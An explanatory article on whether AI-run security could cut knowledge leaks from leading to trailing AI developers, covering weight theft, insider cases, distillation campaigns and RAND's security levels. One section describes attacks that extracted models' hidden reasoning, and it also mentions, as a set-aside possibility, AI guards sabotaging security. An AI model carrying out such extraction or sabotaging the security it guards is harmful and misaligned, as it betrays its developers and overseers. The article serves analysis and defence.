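# AI-strengthened secrecy and the flow of knowledge from leading to trailing AI developers

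## The claim and the concepts behind it

AI-strengthened secrecy is the use of a developer's own AI systems to keep its models and research methods from competitors. In the study of AI races, the leader is the company or country with the most capable AI, and followers trail it by months or years. Followers advance partly through their own research and partly through knowledge that reaches them from the leader. One claim about the future of these races is that better AI will improve the leader's security, which will reduce the knowledge that leaks to followers and widen the lead. The wider lead may then give the leader a further security advantage, so that the process reinforces itself.

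Much of the writing on this topic focuses on the United States and China, but most of the reasoning applies equally to two companies in the same city.

### What a thief could take

A trained AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model does its tasks well and can be stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without having paid to develop it. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who studies AI security at the American research organisation RAND, describes the weights as the product of several costly inputs: computing power, enormous amounts of training data, and improvements in training methods. He cites cost estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. Both models date from 2023, and he expected costs to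 keep rising rapidly.

Those improvements in method are worth stealing in their own right. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that Nevo co-authored, defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, is one example. Others include a new way of cleaning training data at scale or a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run. An insight such as a training recipe can exist in several places at once, as code, in an internal document and in its inventors' memories. Participants in the RAND team's expert workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer could be small enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

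Stolen weights give a follower a working capability at once, with no research of its own, but the leader's next release will outclass that model. A stolen insight gives the follower a better way of building models, which it can apply to generation after generation until the field moves on or everyone else has found the same thing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that obtained the method before its inventors described it in public would have had nothing to deploy that day, but every language model it trained from then on would have been markedly more usable.

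The value of an insight therefore depends on who steals it. A training recipe is of little direct use to a group without chips, data and engineers, although the group could sell it to someone better equipped. Stolen weights are different, because anyone with the chips to run them can use them. So stolen insights most help a follower that is already a serious developer, which is also the kind of follower a leader has most reason to fear.

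Together, insights account for a great deal of progress. For language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, according to the RAND report. That is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year from better methods alone. A follower that received all of those methods promptly could make up for much of a chip shortage.

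The two assets partly overlap. Access to a model's weights can reveal some of the methods that produced it. And if a model can do AI research, its weights can also be used to build later models, so someone who steals only the weights gets both kinds of advantage.

### Gap, lead and leak

A knowledge spillover is any gain a follower gets from the leader's knowledge, whether the follower stole it, copied it lawfully or worked it out by watching the leader. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recalls the best-known lawful case: Google developed the transformer and published it in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used the design to overtake Google.

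Suppose that the leader in an AI race stands at 160 points on some scale of capability and the follower at 100, and that both gain ten points a month. The capability gap is 60 points. The leader's raw lead is six months, because it was at 100 points six months ago. Two of the follower's ten points a month come from its own work. This is its own research speed, the pace it would keep if nothing reached it from the leader. The other eight points are spillovers. The leak rate is the percentage of the capability gap that spillovers close each month, here a little over 13 percent.

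Suppose the leader now stops. The follower's catch-up time, the time it then needs to draw level, is about 12 months, or twice the raw lead. It would be six months if the follower kept gaining ten points a month, but its progress slows because the leak rate stays at 13 percent of a shrinking gap. After six months the follower has covered about 41 of the 60 points, and spillovers add only two and a half points a month. The remaining 19 points take about six more months.

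If the leader instead continues at full speed but the spillovers stop, the follower gains two points a month against the leader's ten. The gap, which had held steady at 60 points, then widens by eight points a month, which illustrates the last step of the claim.

The numbers in the example match a simplified case in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of two rival AI programmes in which "diffusion" means the flow of knowledge from leader to follower. In that case too, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Gan took both figures as inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had offered them as its own judgments, and calculated that about four-fifths of the follower's progress must come from the leader for the two figures to be consistent. Gan states that the model implies this share and that no one has measured it directly.

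The raw lead is the easiest of these quantities for outsiders to estimate, because they can test both sides' models and compare dates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, estimates that Chinese models are an average of seven months behind American ones, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14, so six months is a reasonable figure for an example. Outsiders cannot infer the leak rate from the lead alone. A follower could be seven months behind because it receives a great deal of knowledge from the leader or because its own research is nearly as fast, and the two cases look the same until something interrupts the flow.

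Another limit of the leak rate is that it only describes steady flows well, such as the spread of ideas through publications, job changes and conversations. The theft of a weights file is a single event that may not happen for years and then closes much of the gap at once. An average monthly rate hides that difference, and a leader that has stopped the steady flow could still lose its position through one theft.

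### From locking down the labs to letting AI guard them

The argument that AI developers must protect their secrets far better than they do predates the idea of using AI to protect them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024 in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He wrote that thousands of people at the leading American companies had access to the most important secrets, which were protected no better than those of an ordinary start-up. His more original point was that insights needed the strongest protection years before weights did. A stolen copy of GPT-4, he argued, would do little for China without the recipe behind it, and weights would be worth a state's full effort only once they belonged to a system near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.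 But researchers were already inventing the methods for building that system, and later improvements in security can't make a leaked method secret again.

He estimated that better methods were raising computing efficiency by about half an order of magnitude each year, close to the threefold gain that the RAND report gives. If American developers could keep several years of such gains to themselves, the advantage could equal having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. By comparison, he estimated that American export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold. He also expected the existing approach to run out of training data, so that a follower without the leader's next big idea would be stuck, however many chips it had.

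Aschenbrenner's figure of 10 to 100 is best read as the advantage that near-perfect secrecy might eventually give a leader. It is much too high as an estimate of what the companies had to lose at the time. At a threefold improvement a year, a tenfold advantage takes about two years to build up and a hundredfold advantage about four, and only if followers neither obtain the leader's methods nor find equivalents in that time. If followers' methods trail by the same seven months as their models, the advantage is only about twofold.

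He also predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026. The size of the lead does not show whether he was right, because Chinese developers' own research and lawful copying would also have kept them close.

He took his precedent from the atomic bomb project. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had made a faulty measurement of their own. With no other to check it against, they gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner says doomed their project. The case shows that withholding one small result can matter enormously, but not how often it does. The outcome also depended on a rival's mistake, which the leader had no way to bring about.

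Model weights come into his argument later. He worried most about the theft of a model able to do AI research, just as such models began to speed up their own improvement. A country that had been far behind could immediately use the stolen copies to develop the next generation, and the leader would lose its advantage. He expected that defending against this would require a government effort and slow research down. He thought a country would still be better off working at 90 percent of full speed and keeping its advantage than working at full speed and having a rival take everything.

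*Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2024, pointed out that Aschenbrenner and RAND, in its earlier work on protecting weights, had both reasoned as though people would do the guarding. By assumption, though, the leader has powerful AI during the period when security matters most. Some security policies are impractical for a human organisation because they take too much labour, or because someone would have to guard the guards. Abundant AI labour could make them practical. If so, the trade-off between secrecy and speed that Aschenbrenner accepted might largely disappear.

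The post claims less than its title suggests. Its author is "very unsure" whether the total risk would fall radically, and sets aside the possibility that the AI guards might sabotage security. The author is more confident in a prediction about insiders, people with legitimate access, who try to steal substantial amounts of data. That prediction fits weights, which are large files, much better than insights, since a valuable insight may be shorter than an email.

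Different people have examined parts of the argument that better AI would widen the lead, but none of these sources contains the whole claim. Aschenbrenner connects leaks to the size of the lead, but assumes human defenders. The LessWrong post connects AI to security, but barely covers races. Gan calculates how less leakage would lengthen a follower's catch-up time and attributes the reduction to better security, but doesn't address what that security would cost or whether anyone could achieve it.

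### Three separate questions

RAND grades security on five levels, from stopping amateurs to plausibly stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The claim holds only if AI can raise a leading developer's security to the upper end of that scale without crippling its research. Attackers will have AI too, so a more capable defender is not necessarily safer.

The leak rate has a closable part, which better security could stop, and a remaining part, which passes without any breach. For example, a leader that sells access to its models shows followers what those models can do, however good its security is. The Lawfare essay is sceptical, arguing that knowledge is extremely hard to contain and that in AI a leader's acceleration has often pulled competitors along. A constant leak rate would produce the same pattern, because a leader that speeds ahead widens the gap, and the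 same percentage of a wider gap is a larger amount of knowledge. The claim about secrecy requires the rate itself to fall. The transformer is weak evidence against that, because Google published the design instead of trying to hide it.

If less knowledge leaks to followers, how fast the lead grows depends heavily on how good their own research is. In the example above, the follower earned two of its ten monthly points from its own research, so without spillovers the gap grew by eight points a month. If it had earned five that way, the gap would have grown by only five a month. An outside observer can't tell these two cases apart while the knowledge still flows.

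## The routes by which a leader's knowledge reaches followers

The effect that better security could have on the leak rate depends on how the knowledge travels. A thief has to get past the leader's defences, but customers are given access to its products, and former employees have already left with whatever they remember. Followers also read what the leader publishes, study what it sells, and discover some things for themselves.

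### Theft of weights, code and documents

The large size of model weights makes them harder to steal. Copying a ten-terabyte model over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about nine days. At a tenth of that speed it takes three months, which gives the leader time to notice the traffic or replace the model with a better one. A leader that keeps its weights in a few data centres and limits what can leave them could in principle close this route.

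In the best-known leak of a model's weights, Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. The episode shows how quickly a file spreads once many people have it. Because nobody had to break in, it is weak evidence of how well a state could steal weights from a well-guarded data centre.

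Code and documents are smaller, and an employee who handles them every day can copy them without looking out of place. The case of Linwei Ding, whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019, has the fullest public record. Prosecutors charged that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and May 2023. According to the charges in EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, the files described Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives the figure from the trial as more than 500 files. During the same period a Chinese start-up offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. One of his company's documents mentioned experience with Google's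 computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said that while he was in China he had an intern use his Google identification card so that he would seem to be at work.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, let the trade-secret convictions stand but threw out the espionage convictions, because the evidence was too weak to show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered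 him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

The courts have established a theft by an insider, but not an operation by a state. The conviction also doesn't show that anyone used the files to build a better model, and the files concerned computing infrastructure, not training recipes. A leading developer should still worry that a feeble thief was able to copy files for a year. Cases reach court only when the thief is caught, so the public record over-represents careless thieves, and a competent operation might never appear in it.

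Even so, better security can limit this kind of copying, except when the information is short enough to memorise. Files pass through systems that the leader owns, so it can restrict who opens them and watch for unusual transfers.

### Staff who leave, and people who talk

Employees who change jobs take knowledge with them even if they take no files. They know which methods worked and which failed, and a new employer can use this knowledge from their first day, saving months by not repeating failed experiments. Trade-secret law forbids people to pass on a former employer's secrets but allows them to use their general skill and experience, and for a researcher the two are hard to separate. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, does not enforce contracts that bar staff from joining a competitor.

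For that reason, lawsuits tend to focus on copied files. In the best-known case, Waymo accused Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 files before he left Google's self-driving car project in 2016 to found a company that Uber soon bought. Waymo's case would have been much weaker if he had left with only his memories. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth roughly $245 million. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and received an 18-month sentence, but a presidential pardon in January 2021 spared him from serving it.

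Security measures can't contain what a departing employee already knows. They can only reduce the loss in advance, by limiting what each employee knows or by keeping down the number of employees who know a great deal. Apart from security, a leader can pay people enough to stay.

Casual conversation conveys less at a time, so it suits insights that take only a few sentences to explain, such as a new prompt format or a tuning trick. A rival can also learn from it which line of research is succeeding. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated approaches through people, and weaknesses in the defender's own staffing and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. These make up a good part of the 44 attack vectors in the RAND team's catalogue. An engineer who says too much at a party or in a conference talk may not realise he leaked anything, and technical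 controls alone cannot stop him.

Nobody has measured how much knowledge passes through conversation. Conversations leave no record, and a follower that benefits from one has no reason to disclose it. Anyone estimating the leak rate therefore has to infer this part of the flow from its supposed effects.

### Publication and open-weight releases

A published paper transfers an insight more completely than most thefts could, because its authors are trying to explain the method. It also reaches every follower on the same day. Reinforcement learning from human feedback reached the whole field through papers published in 2017 and 2022, so followers did not need to steal it.

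A leader can stop its knowledge from spreading through publication by deciding not to publish, which requires no advance in security, with or without AI. The leading companies have partly done this. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. The drawback is that many researchers want credit for their work and may prefer an employer that lets them publish.

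An open-weight release lets anyone download a model's weights, so followers can lawfully get what they would otherwise have to steal. The leader can limit this route too, by keeping its best model closed and releasing only older or smaller ones. Open releases by followers still matter to the race, because the first follower to reach a given level can bring all the others to it within a day by releasing its model.

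Knowledge can also flow to developers in the leading country. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a claim by the South China Morning Post that the American company Thinking Machines used other models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. A leak rate that counts only knowledge moving from leader to follower omits such exchanges.

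### What a product gives away

Anyone can study a product that is on sale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can infer part of a model's architecture from its published test results, outputs and response times. Some insights are much easier to detect from the outside than others. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished model, whereas the RAND team cites reasoning models as an example of a concept outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer.

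Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, a preview of o1, on 12 September 2024. It hid the steps from users and kept the training method secret, but announced that reinforcement learning had produced the improvement and that accuracy rose when the model spent longer reasoning before it answered. Ten weeks later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1, DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and a paper describing the training method, and reported scores close to o1's on several tests of mathematics and programming.

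DeepSeek may have moved that quickly because it was already working on similar ideas, or because it learned from OpenAI's announcement which idea to pursue. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, stress a third explanation, copying. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they allege that DeepSeek trained R1 and its sister model V3 on the outputs of a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025.

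The release dates of the models on the agencies' list fit the original R1 poorly. Claude 3.7, the earliest Claude model listed, came out in February 2025, a month after R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that September, after the period in question. These models could only have contributed to later versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have supplied data for the original R1, but neither was a reasoning model, and o1 is not on the list. Copying may well have made R1 cheaper or better, but its central idea more likely came from OpenAI's announcement and DeepSeek's own research, neither of which OpenAI's security team could have stopped.

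### Distillation through paid access

Inspecting a leader's model shows a follower what it can do, while distillation lets the follower train its own model to do the same. The follower sends the leader's model a very large number of questions or tasks, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The follower does not need access to the leader's weights, but it still needs a reasonably good model of its own and the chips to train it.

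A follower can train its model on the answers of a leader's model and, if it can obtain the reasoning behind them, on each step towards a solution. It can also use the leader's model to grade its own model's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek giving Claude grading tasks with set criteria, so that DeepSeek could use Claude's grades as the reward signal when training its own model by reinforcement learning.

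The same February post accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of running distillation campaigns through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, the companies bought access from proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. This route can also be fast. According to the post, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

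In a later letter to American lawmakers, described by Lawfare, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of running a campaign in the spring. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven Chinese developers and a much larger Alibaba campaign. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives that report's totals for several of the others. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a July operation aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI but was unsure whether everyone involved was working for the same actor. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model* gives the figures for that campaign.

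| Accuser and date | Accused | Period of activity | Alleged volume | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | not stated | over 150,000 exchanges | about 24,000 for these three developers together |
| | Moonshot AI | not stated | over 3.4 million | |
| | MiniMax | not stated | over 13 million | |
| Anthropic's letter, in Lawfare | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | over 25,000 |
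| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| | Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | not stated |
| | Zhipu | June to July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | core cluster linked to Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July | over 4,000 on those days, over 15,000 in all |

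The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping months, so they cannot simply be added. The jump from 16 million exchanges in February to nearly 190 million for four developers in September probably reflects real growth, but Anthropic had also become better at detection. OpenAI's much smaller number counts only requests that followed one extraction pattern. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI gave no success rate and called the attempts "not necessarily successful".

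According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, then turned the transcripts into training data for three versions of its Qwen model. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are said to have given Claude's answers to some customers who thought they were using a Chinese model, and to have saved those answers for training. Real people's questions are varied, so this traffic should be harder to spot than the repetitive prompts that Anthropic used to recognise earlier campaigns.

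According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude for AI research itself, including work on its training infrastructure, its reinforcement-learning environments and the design of new models. This differs from distillation because a good research assistant stays useful even after a follower has caught up, whereas a model trained on a teacher's answers has less and less to learn as it approaches the teacher's level. Distillation can therefore be described as a leak that closes a share of the gap.

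The Chinese government called the American claims "unfounded accusations" and said that distillation was common throughout the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Moonshot AI denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. The three companies that Anthropic first accused in February had not replied by the time TechInformed published its account. Companies commonly distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling another company's model through false accounts and against the seller's terms.

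There is reasonably good evidence that large campaigns took place. Anthropic says it used network addresses and request data to trace accounts, in DeepSeek's case to specific researchers. OpenAI separately linked its July campaign to people around Moonshot AI. But outsiders cannot check the underlying records, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion. It supports controls on chip exports to China and argues that distillation explains much of the progress that others cite as proof that the controls have failed.

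The effect on the accused companies' models is far less certain. The three agencies call distillation "the critical core" of these companies' development, but they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those show how much the companies wanted the data, which doesn't establish how much they gained from it. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot AI distilled even includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns harvested. That makes a benefit plausible, but the experiments don't show what share of Qwen's or Kimi's progress came from Claude.

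### Defending a model that is for sale

Hiding the reasoning is the most direct defence, since the customer still gets an answer but the follower cannot see the steps that led to it. To avoid storing the reasoning, providers have often sent it in encrypted form to the customer's software, which returned it with the next request. The attackers OpenAI describes copied an encrypted block from one conversation into another and asked the model there, which could read the block, to write it out in plain text. Independent researchers had found a similar weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where a company's weaker model would write out the hidden reasoning of its stronger one. After they reported it, the same attacks stopped working.

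Attackers also search systematically for new weaknesses. Anthropic saw one developer run a trial of more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Nearly all failed, and the developer built a larger campaign on the few that succeeded.

A second defence is to screen accounts. Sellers look for suspicious patterns of use, demand proof of identity and share warnings with one another. The American agencies add a more aggressive measure, in which a seller that suspects distillation subtly alters its answers to make the stolen data less useful. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports early results from Anthropic, which said its new safeguards had cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 percent and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. If these results hold up, screening can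 remove most of the flow from one seller, but the figure is Anthropic's own and cannot include campaigns it failed to detect.

A follower that is blocked from distilling one model can switch to another. The same article repeats a claim, from anonymous sources and without published evidence, that the restrictions led DeepSeek and Moonshot AI to distil OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra instead. Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to extract the cyber skills of Anthropic's Claude Fable, found it too well defended and moved on to the older Opus 4.6. If several companies near the frontier sell comparable models, how much followers can collect depends largely on the company with the weakest defences. A leader that protects only its newest model still lets followers learn from the previous one.

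Developers can avoid account screening entirely by buying transcripts. Some proxy services secretly save their customers' conversations with American models and sell the transcripts to developers. Each conversation may have come from a person with an ordinary purpose, so there is no suspicious account to ban.

The surest defence against distillation is to keep the model off the market. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. The American agencies allege that Moonshot AI took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, which is on general sale, to train Kimi K3. This difference is expected, since nobody can query a model without access to it, but it shows that withholding a model prevents distillation, which screening has so far failed to do.

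All these measures cost the leader some revenue, and the more effective ones cost more. Hiding a model's reasoning is a modest loss for customers who want to check how it reached its answer. Screening slows down new customers, and Anthropic tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, many of which could grow into large ones. An altered answer that reaches an honest customer by mistake is worse, because the customer unknowingly pays for bad work. A leader that refuses to sell in China gives up that whole market.

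Even with better security software, a leader that withholds its best model loses all the revenue the model would have earned, while rivals with slightly weaker models take the customers. It could sell the model later, once it has something better in reserve, but by then the price will have fallen. Since sales help to pay for the next round of training, a company that withholds too much for too long could lose the lead it was trying to protect.

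### Independent rediscovery

Sometimes a follower discovers an insight independently, without learning anything from the leader. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time an insight stays valuable its shelf life, which depends partly on how long someone else takes to discover it. They estimate that shelf life ranges from weeks to years.

Public-key encryption is a clear example of independent rediscovery. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, worked out its principles and kept them secret. Academics in the United States independently developed the same ideas and published them in 1976 and 1977. GCHQ's work stayed secret for more than 20 years, but the secrecy was useful only for the few years before the academics published.

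Rediscovery of this kind counts toward the follower's own research speed, not the leak rate, and secrecy cannot slow it. The distinction is less clear when the follower knows that the leader has succeeded. A team that has seen o1 at work can spend its whole budget on reproducing it, without first having to find out whether the approach is viable. The follower still does the work itself, but what it learns from the leader's product about where to look is a spillover.

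### Why the lag does not measure the leak

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depend on which models one compares. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by about three months on average. The seven-month figure used earlier is its average for Chinese models behind American ones. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight and many of the American ones are closed, but the open-weight group also includes American releases, which may account for part of the difference between the two estimates.

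Neither figure is enough to determine how much of the followers' progress is spillover. In the earlier example of a six-month lag, the follower produced two of its ten monthly points itself, and the leak rate was about 13 percent. If it produced five itself, a leak rate of about 8 percent would keep the lag at six months. If it produced eight, the rate would be about 3 percent.

The comparison also covers only models that outsiders can test, so a leader that keeps its best model to itself looks closer to its followers than it is. If followers distil mainly the skills that popular tests measure, such as programming and mathematics, they will look closer to the leader on those tests than they are on other tasks.

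A sudden interruption to one route would be more informative, because the size of any resulting slowdown among followers would show how much they had been gaining from that route. Anthropic's new safeguards might have provided such a test if Claude had been the only model worth distilling. But if the unverified reports are right that the accused developers moved to GPT-6 Astra, steady progress by those developers would not show that distillation was unimportant.

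### Closable and remaining leak

Some routes can be closed only in part, and the rest is remaining leak. Distillation has two rows in the table below because account screening can catch fraudulent accounts but cannot stop someone from reselling conversations. Publication and open-weight releases count as remaining leak because they involve no breach, although the leader can end both whenever it chooses.

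| Route | What passes | How fast | What could stop it | Kind of leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | a finished model | days to months, depending on file size and connection | guarding a few known locations and limiting outgoing traffic | closable |
| Theft of code and documents | designs, software, training recipes | minutes to copy, longer to put to use | restricting access and watching for unusual copying | closable, except for what a person can memorise |
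| Staff who change employer | experience, including of what failed | from the first day in the new job | letting fewer people know less, before they leave | partly closable |
| Casual talk | short ideas, and news of what is working | days | compartmentalization and limits on contact with outsiders | partly closable |
| Publication | a method with full explanation | the same day | a decision not to publish | remaining |
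| Open-weight releases | a finished model | the same day | a decision not to release | remaining |
| Inspection of products | proof that something works, and hints about how | days to notice, about four months to reproduce in the case of o1 | withholding the product | remaining |
| Distillation through fraudulent accounts | answers, reasoning and marks for training | starts within a day of a model's release | account screening and hidden reasoning | largely closable, if all leading sellers do it |
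| Distillation from resold conversations | answers, and sometimes reasoning | as fast as resellers collect them | hidden reasoning in part, otherwise withholding the product | mostly remaining |
| Independent rediscovery | nothing, or only the knowledge that it can be done | weeks to years | nothing | none, as it is part of the follower's own research speed |

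## What strong secrecy requires when people run it

Theft and careless talk account for much of the closable leak, and a developer can reduce both without AI. Two RAND reports describe what that would take. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers 38 ways to attack a developer to get its weights. The later report on insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, keeps all 38 and adds six, most of which involve listening to people or watching them, for instance with a hidden microphone or by reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder.

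Both reports sort attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation. Each security level corresponds to one class, so level 3 should stop a class 3 attacker.

| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hobbyists | one, with limited expertise | several days | up to $1,000 |
| 2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets | one, broadly capable | several weeks | up to $10,000 |
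| 3 | criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | ten experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million |
| 4 | leading states, in routine operations | 100, in several professions | a year | up to $10 million |
| 5 | the most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion |

RAND puts insiders in class 3 even though a disgruntled researcher has far less than a million dollars. Its reasons are that insiders already have access and that defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal group.

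Even at the highest levels, a leader would still face some risk of theft. Level 4 should stop most class 4 operations, but the top cyber powers can run more than 100 of these a year, and a country that keeps trying needs to succeed only once. For level 5, RAND claims only that the defenses could plausibly work.

### One researcher's question at five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the effect on daily work by following one request through all five levels. At an imaginary company, the training team has found a recipe that saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Dr. Chen works in another team, which chooses training data. She needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data so her team can decide what to prioritise next.

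At level 1 the company has ordinary good security, such as encrypted messages and two-factor login. Chen opens the training team's files and reads the whole recipe. Any other employee, or an attacker who took over one employee's account, could do the same.

Level 2 introduces the need-to-know principle, which means teams share sensitive work only with people who need it. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team. The head sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. This arrangement depends on managers' judgment and requires few resources. Departing staff also follow a set exit procedure.

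At level 3 the company guards against insider threats by screening new staff, carrying out spot checks, and using software that learns each person's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. It bans personal devices and removable storage from AI research. Each sensitive area of research becomes a compartment with its own codeword, access list and confidentiality agreement. A member of the recipe's compartment writes Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a channel that logs the transfer. The system also raises an alert because no one has sent anything between these two compartments before. Such measures would have made it much harder for Linwei Ding to copy files from Google for a year. RAND expects them to slow work noticeably, but points out that security-conscious defence contractors already accept similar constraints.

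The changes at level 4 are far more disruptive. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls every server Chen's team uses still cannot read the recipe. The company air-gaps the systems that run its most sensitive methods, which means disconnecting them from the internet. Two authorised people must approve Chen's request. Her copy of the summary has a hidden mark that identifies her if it leaks, and any document she bases on it carries the same restrictions. Staff with access to the most sensitive insights must report relationships that could expose them to pressure, get approval for foreign travel and submit to searches when they leave secure areas. They can work remotely only from a few approved locations, and cannot use another company's cloud-based AI to write code.

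At level 5, the people who know the most valuable insights hold government clearances or the equivalent, all from the same country. They work in one top compartment at a time, never remotely, and may have to live on or beside the site. The company restricts their travel and can forbid some of it. Chen no longer knows who works on the recipe. She sends her question to administrators who are not cleared to see technical content. Two researchers inside the compartment write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a removable drive. RAND allows no exceptions, even when a critical system is down.

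### What compartments cost

The scenario doesn't say how long the procedure takes, and the wait may not be its biggest drawback. At level 1, Chen could read the recipe and notice something its inventors had missed. From level 2 up, she gets only an answer to the question she asked, and has to repeat the process for any follow-up. The training team also has to spend time writing summaries. RAND considers the rule against working in two top compartments especially difficult for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

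A leader can still gain from secrecy that slows it down if spillovers fall enough. In the earlier example, the leader gained ten points a month, and the follower matched it with two points from its own work and eight from spillovers. If strict security slows the leader to nine points a month, it must also cut the follower's spillovers from eight points to seven, or by one-eighth, to keep the gap from shrinking. If security halves the leader's speed, spillovers must fall to three points, a cut of more than 60 percent. A modest loss of speed is therefore easy to justify against a distant follower that depends heavily on leaks, but harder to justify against a close competitor that doesn't slow down.

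Nobody has measured where real compartments would fall between these two cases. The RAND team's evidence comes from 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. The team also interviewed eight experts in more depth. Participants judged which attacks each class could carry out and how well the defences would work, and the team compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong. The levels are a careful summary of expert opinion, and no one has tested them against real attackers.

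The experts overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human intelligence gathering, or spying through people, were among the main dangers. The workshop participants ranked human intelligence gathering as their top concern. An intelligence service can bribe or threaten an employee, start a romantic relationship with one, or train its own candidate to win a sensitive job. It can also send someone to a conference dinner to draw a researcher into conversation. Compartments are largely a response to such approaches. They limit what a recruited person can reveal, though they can't prevent the recruitment.

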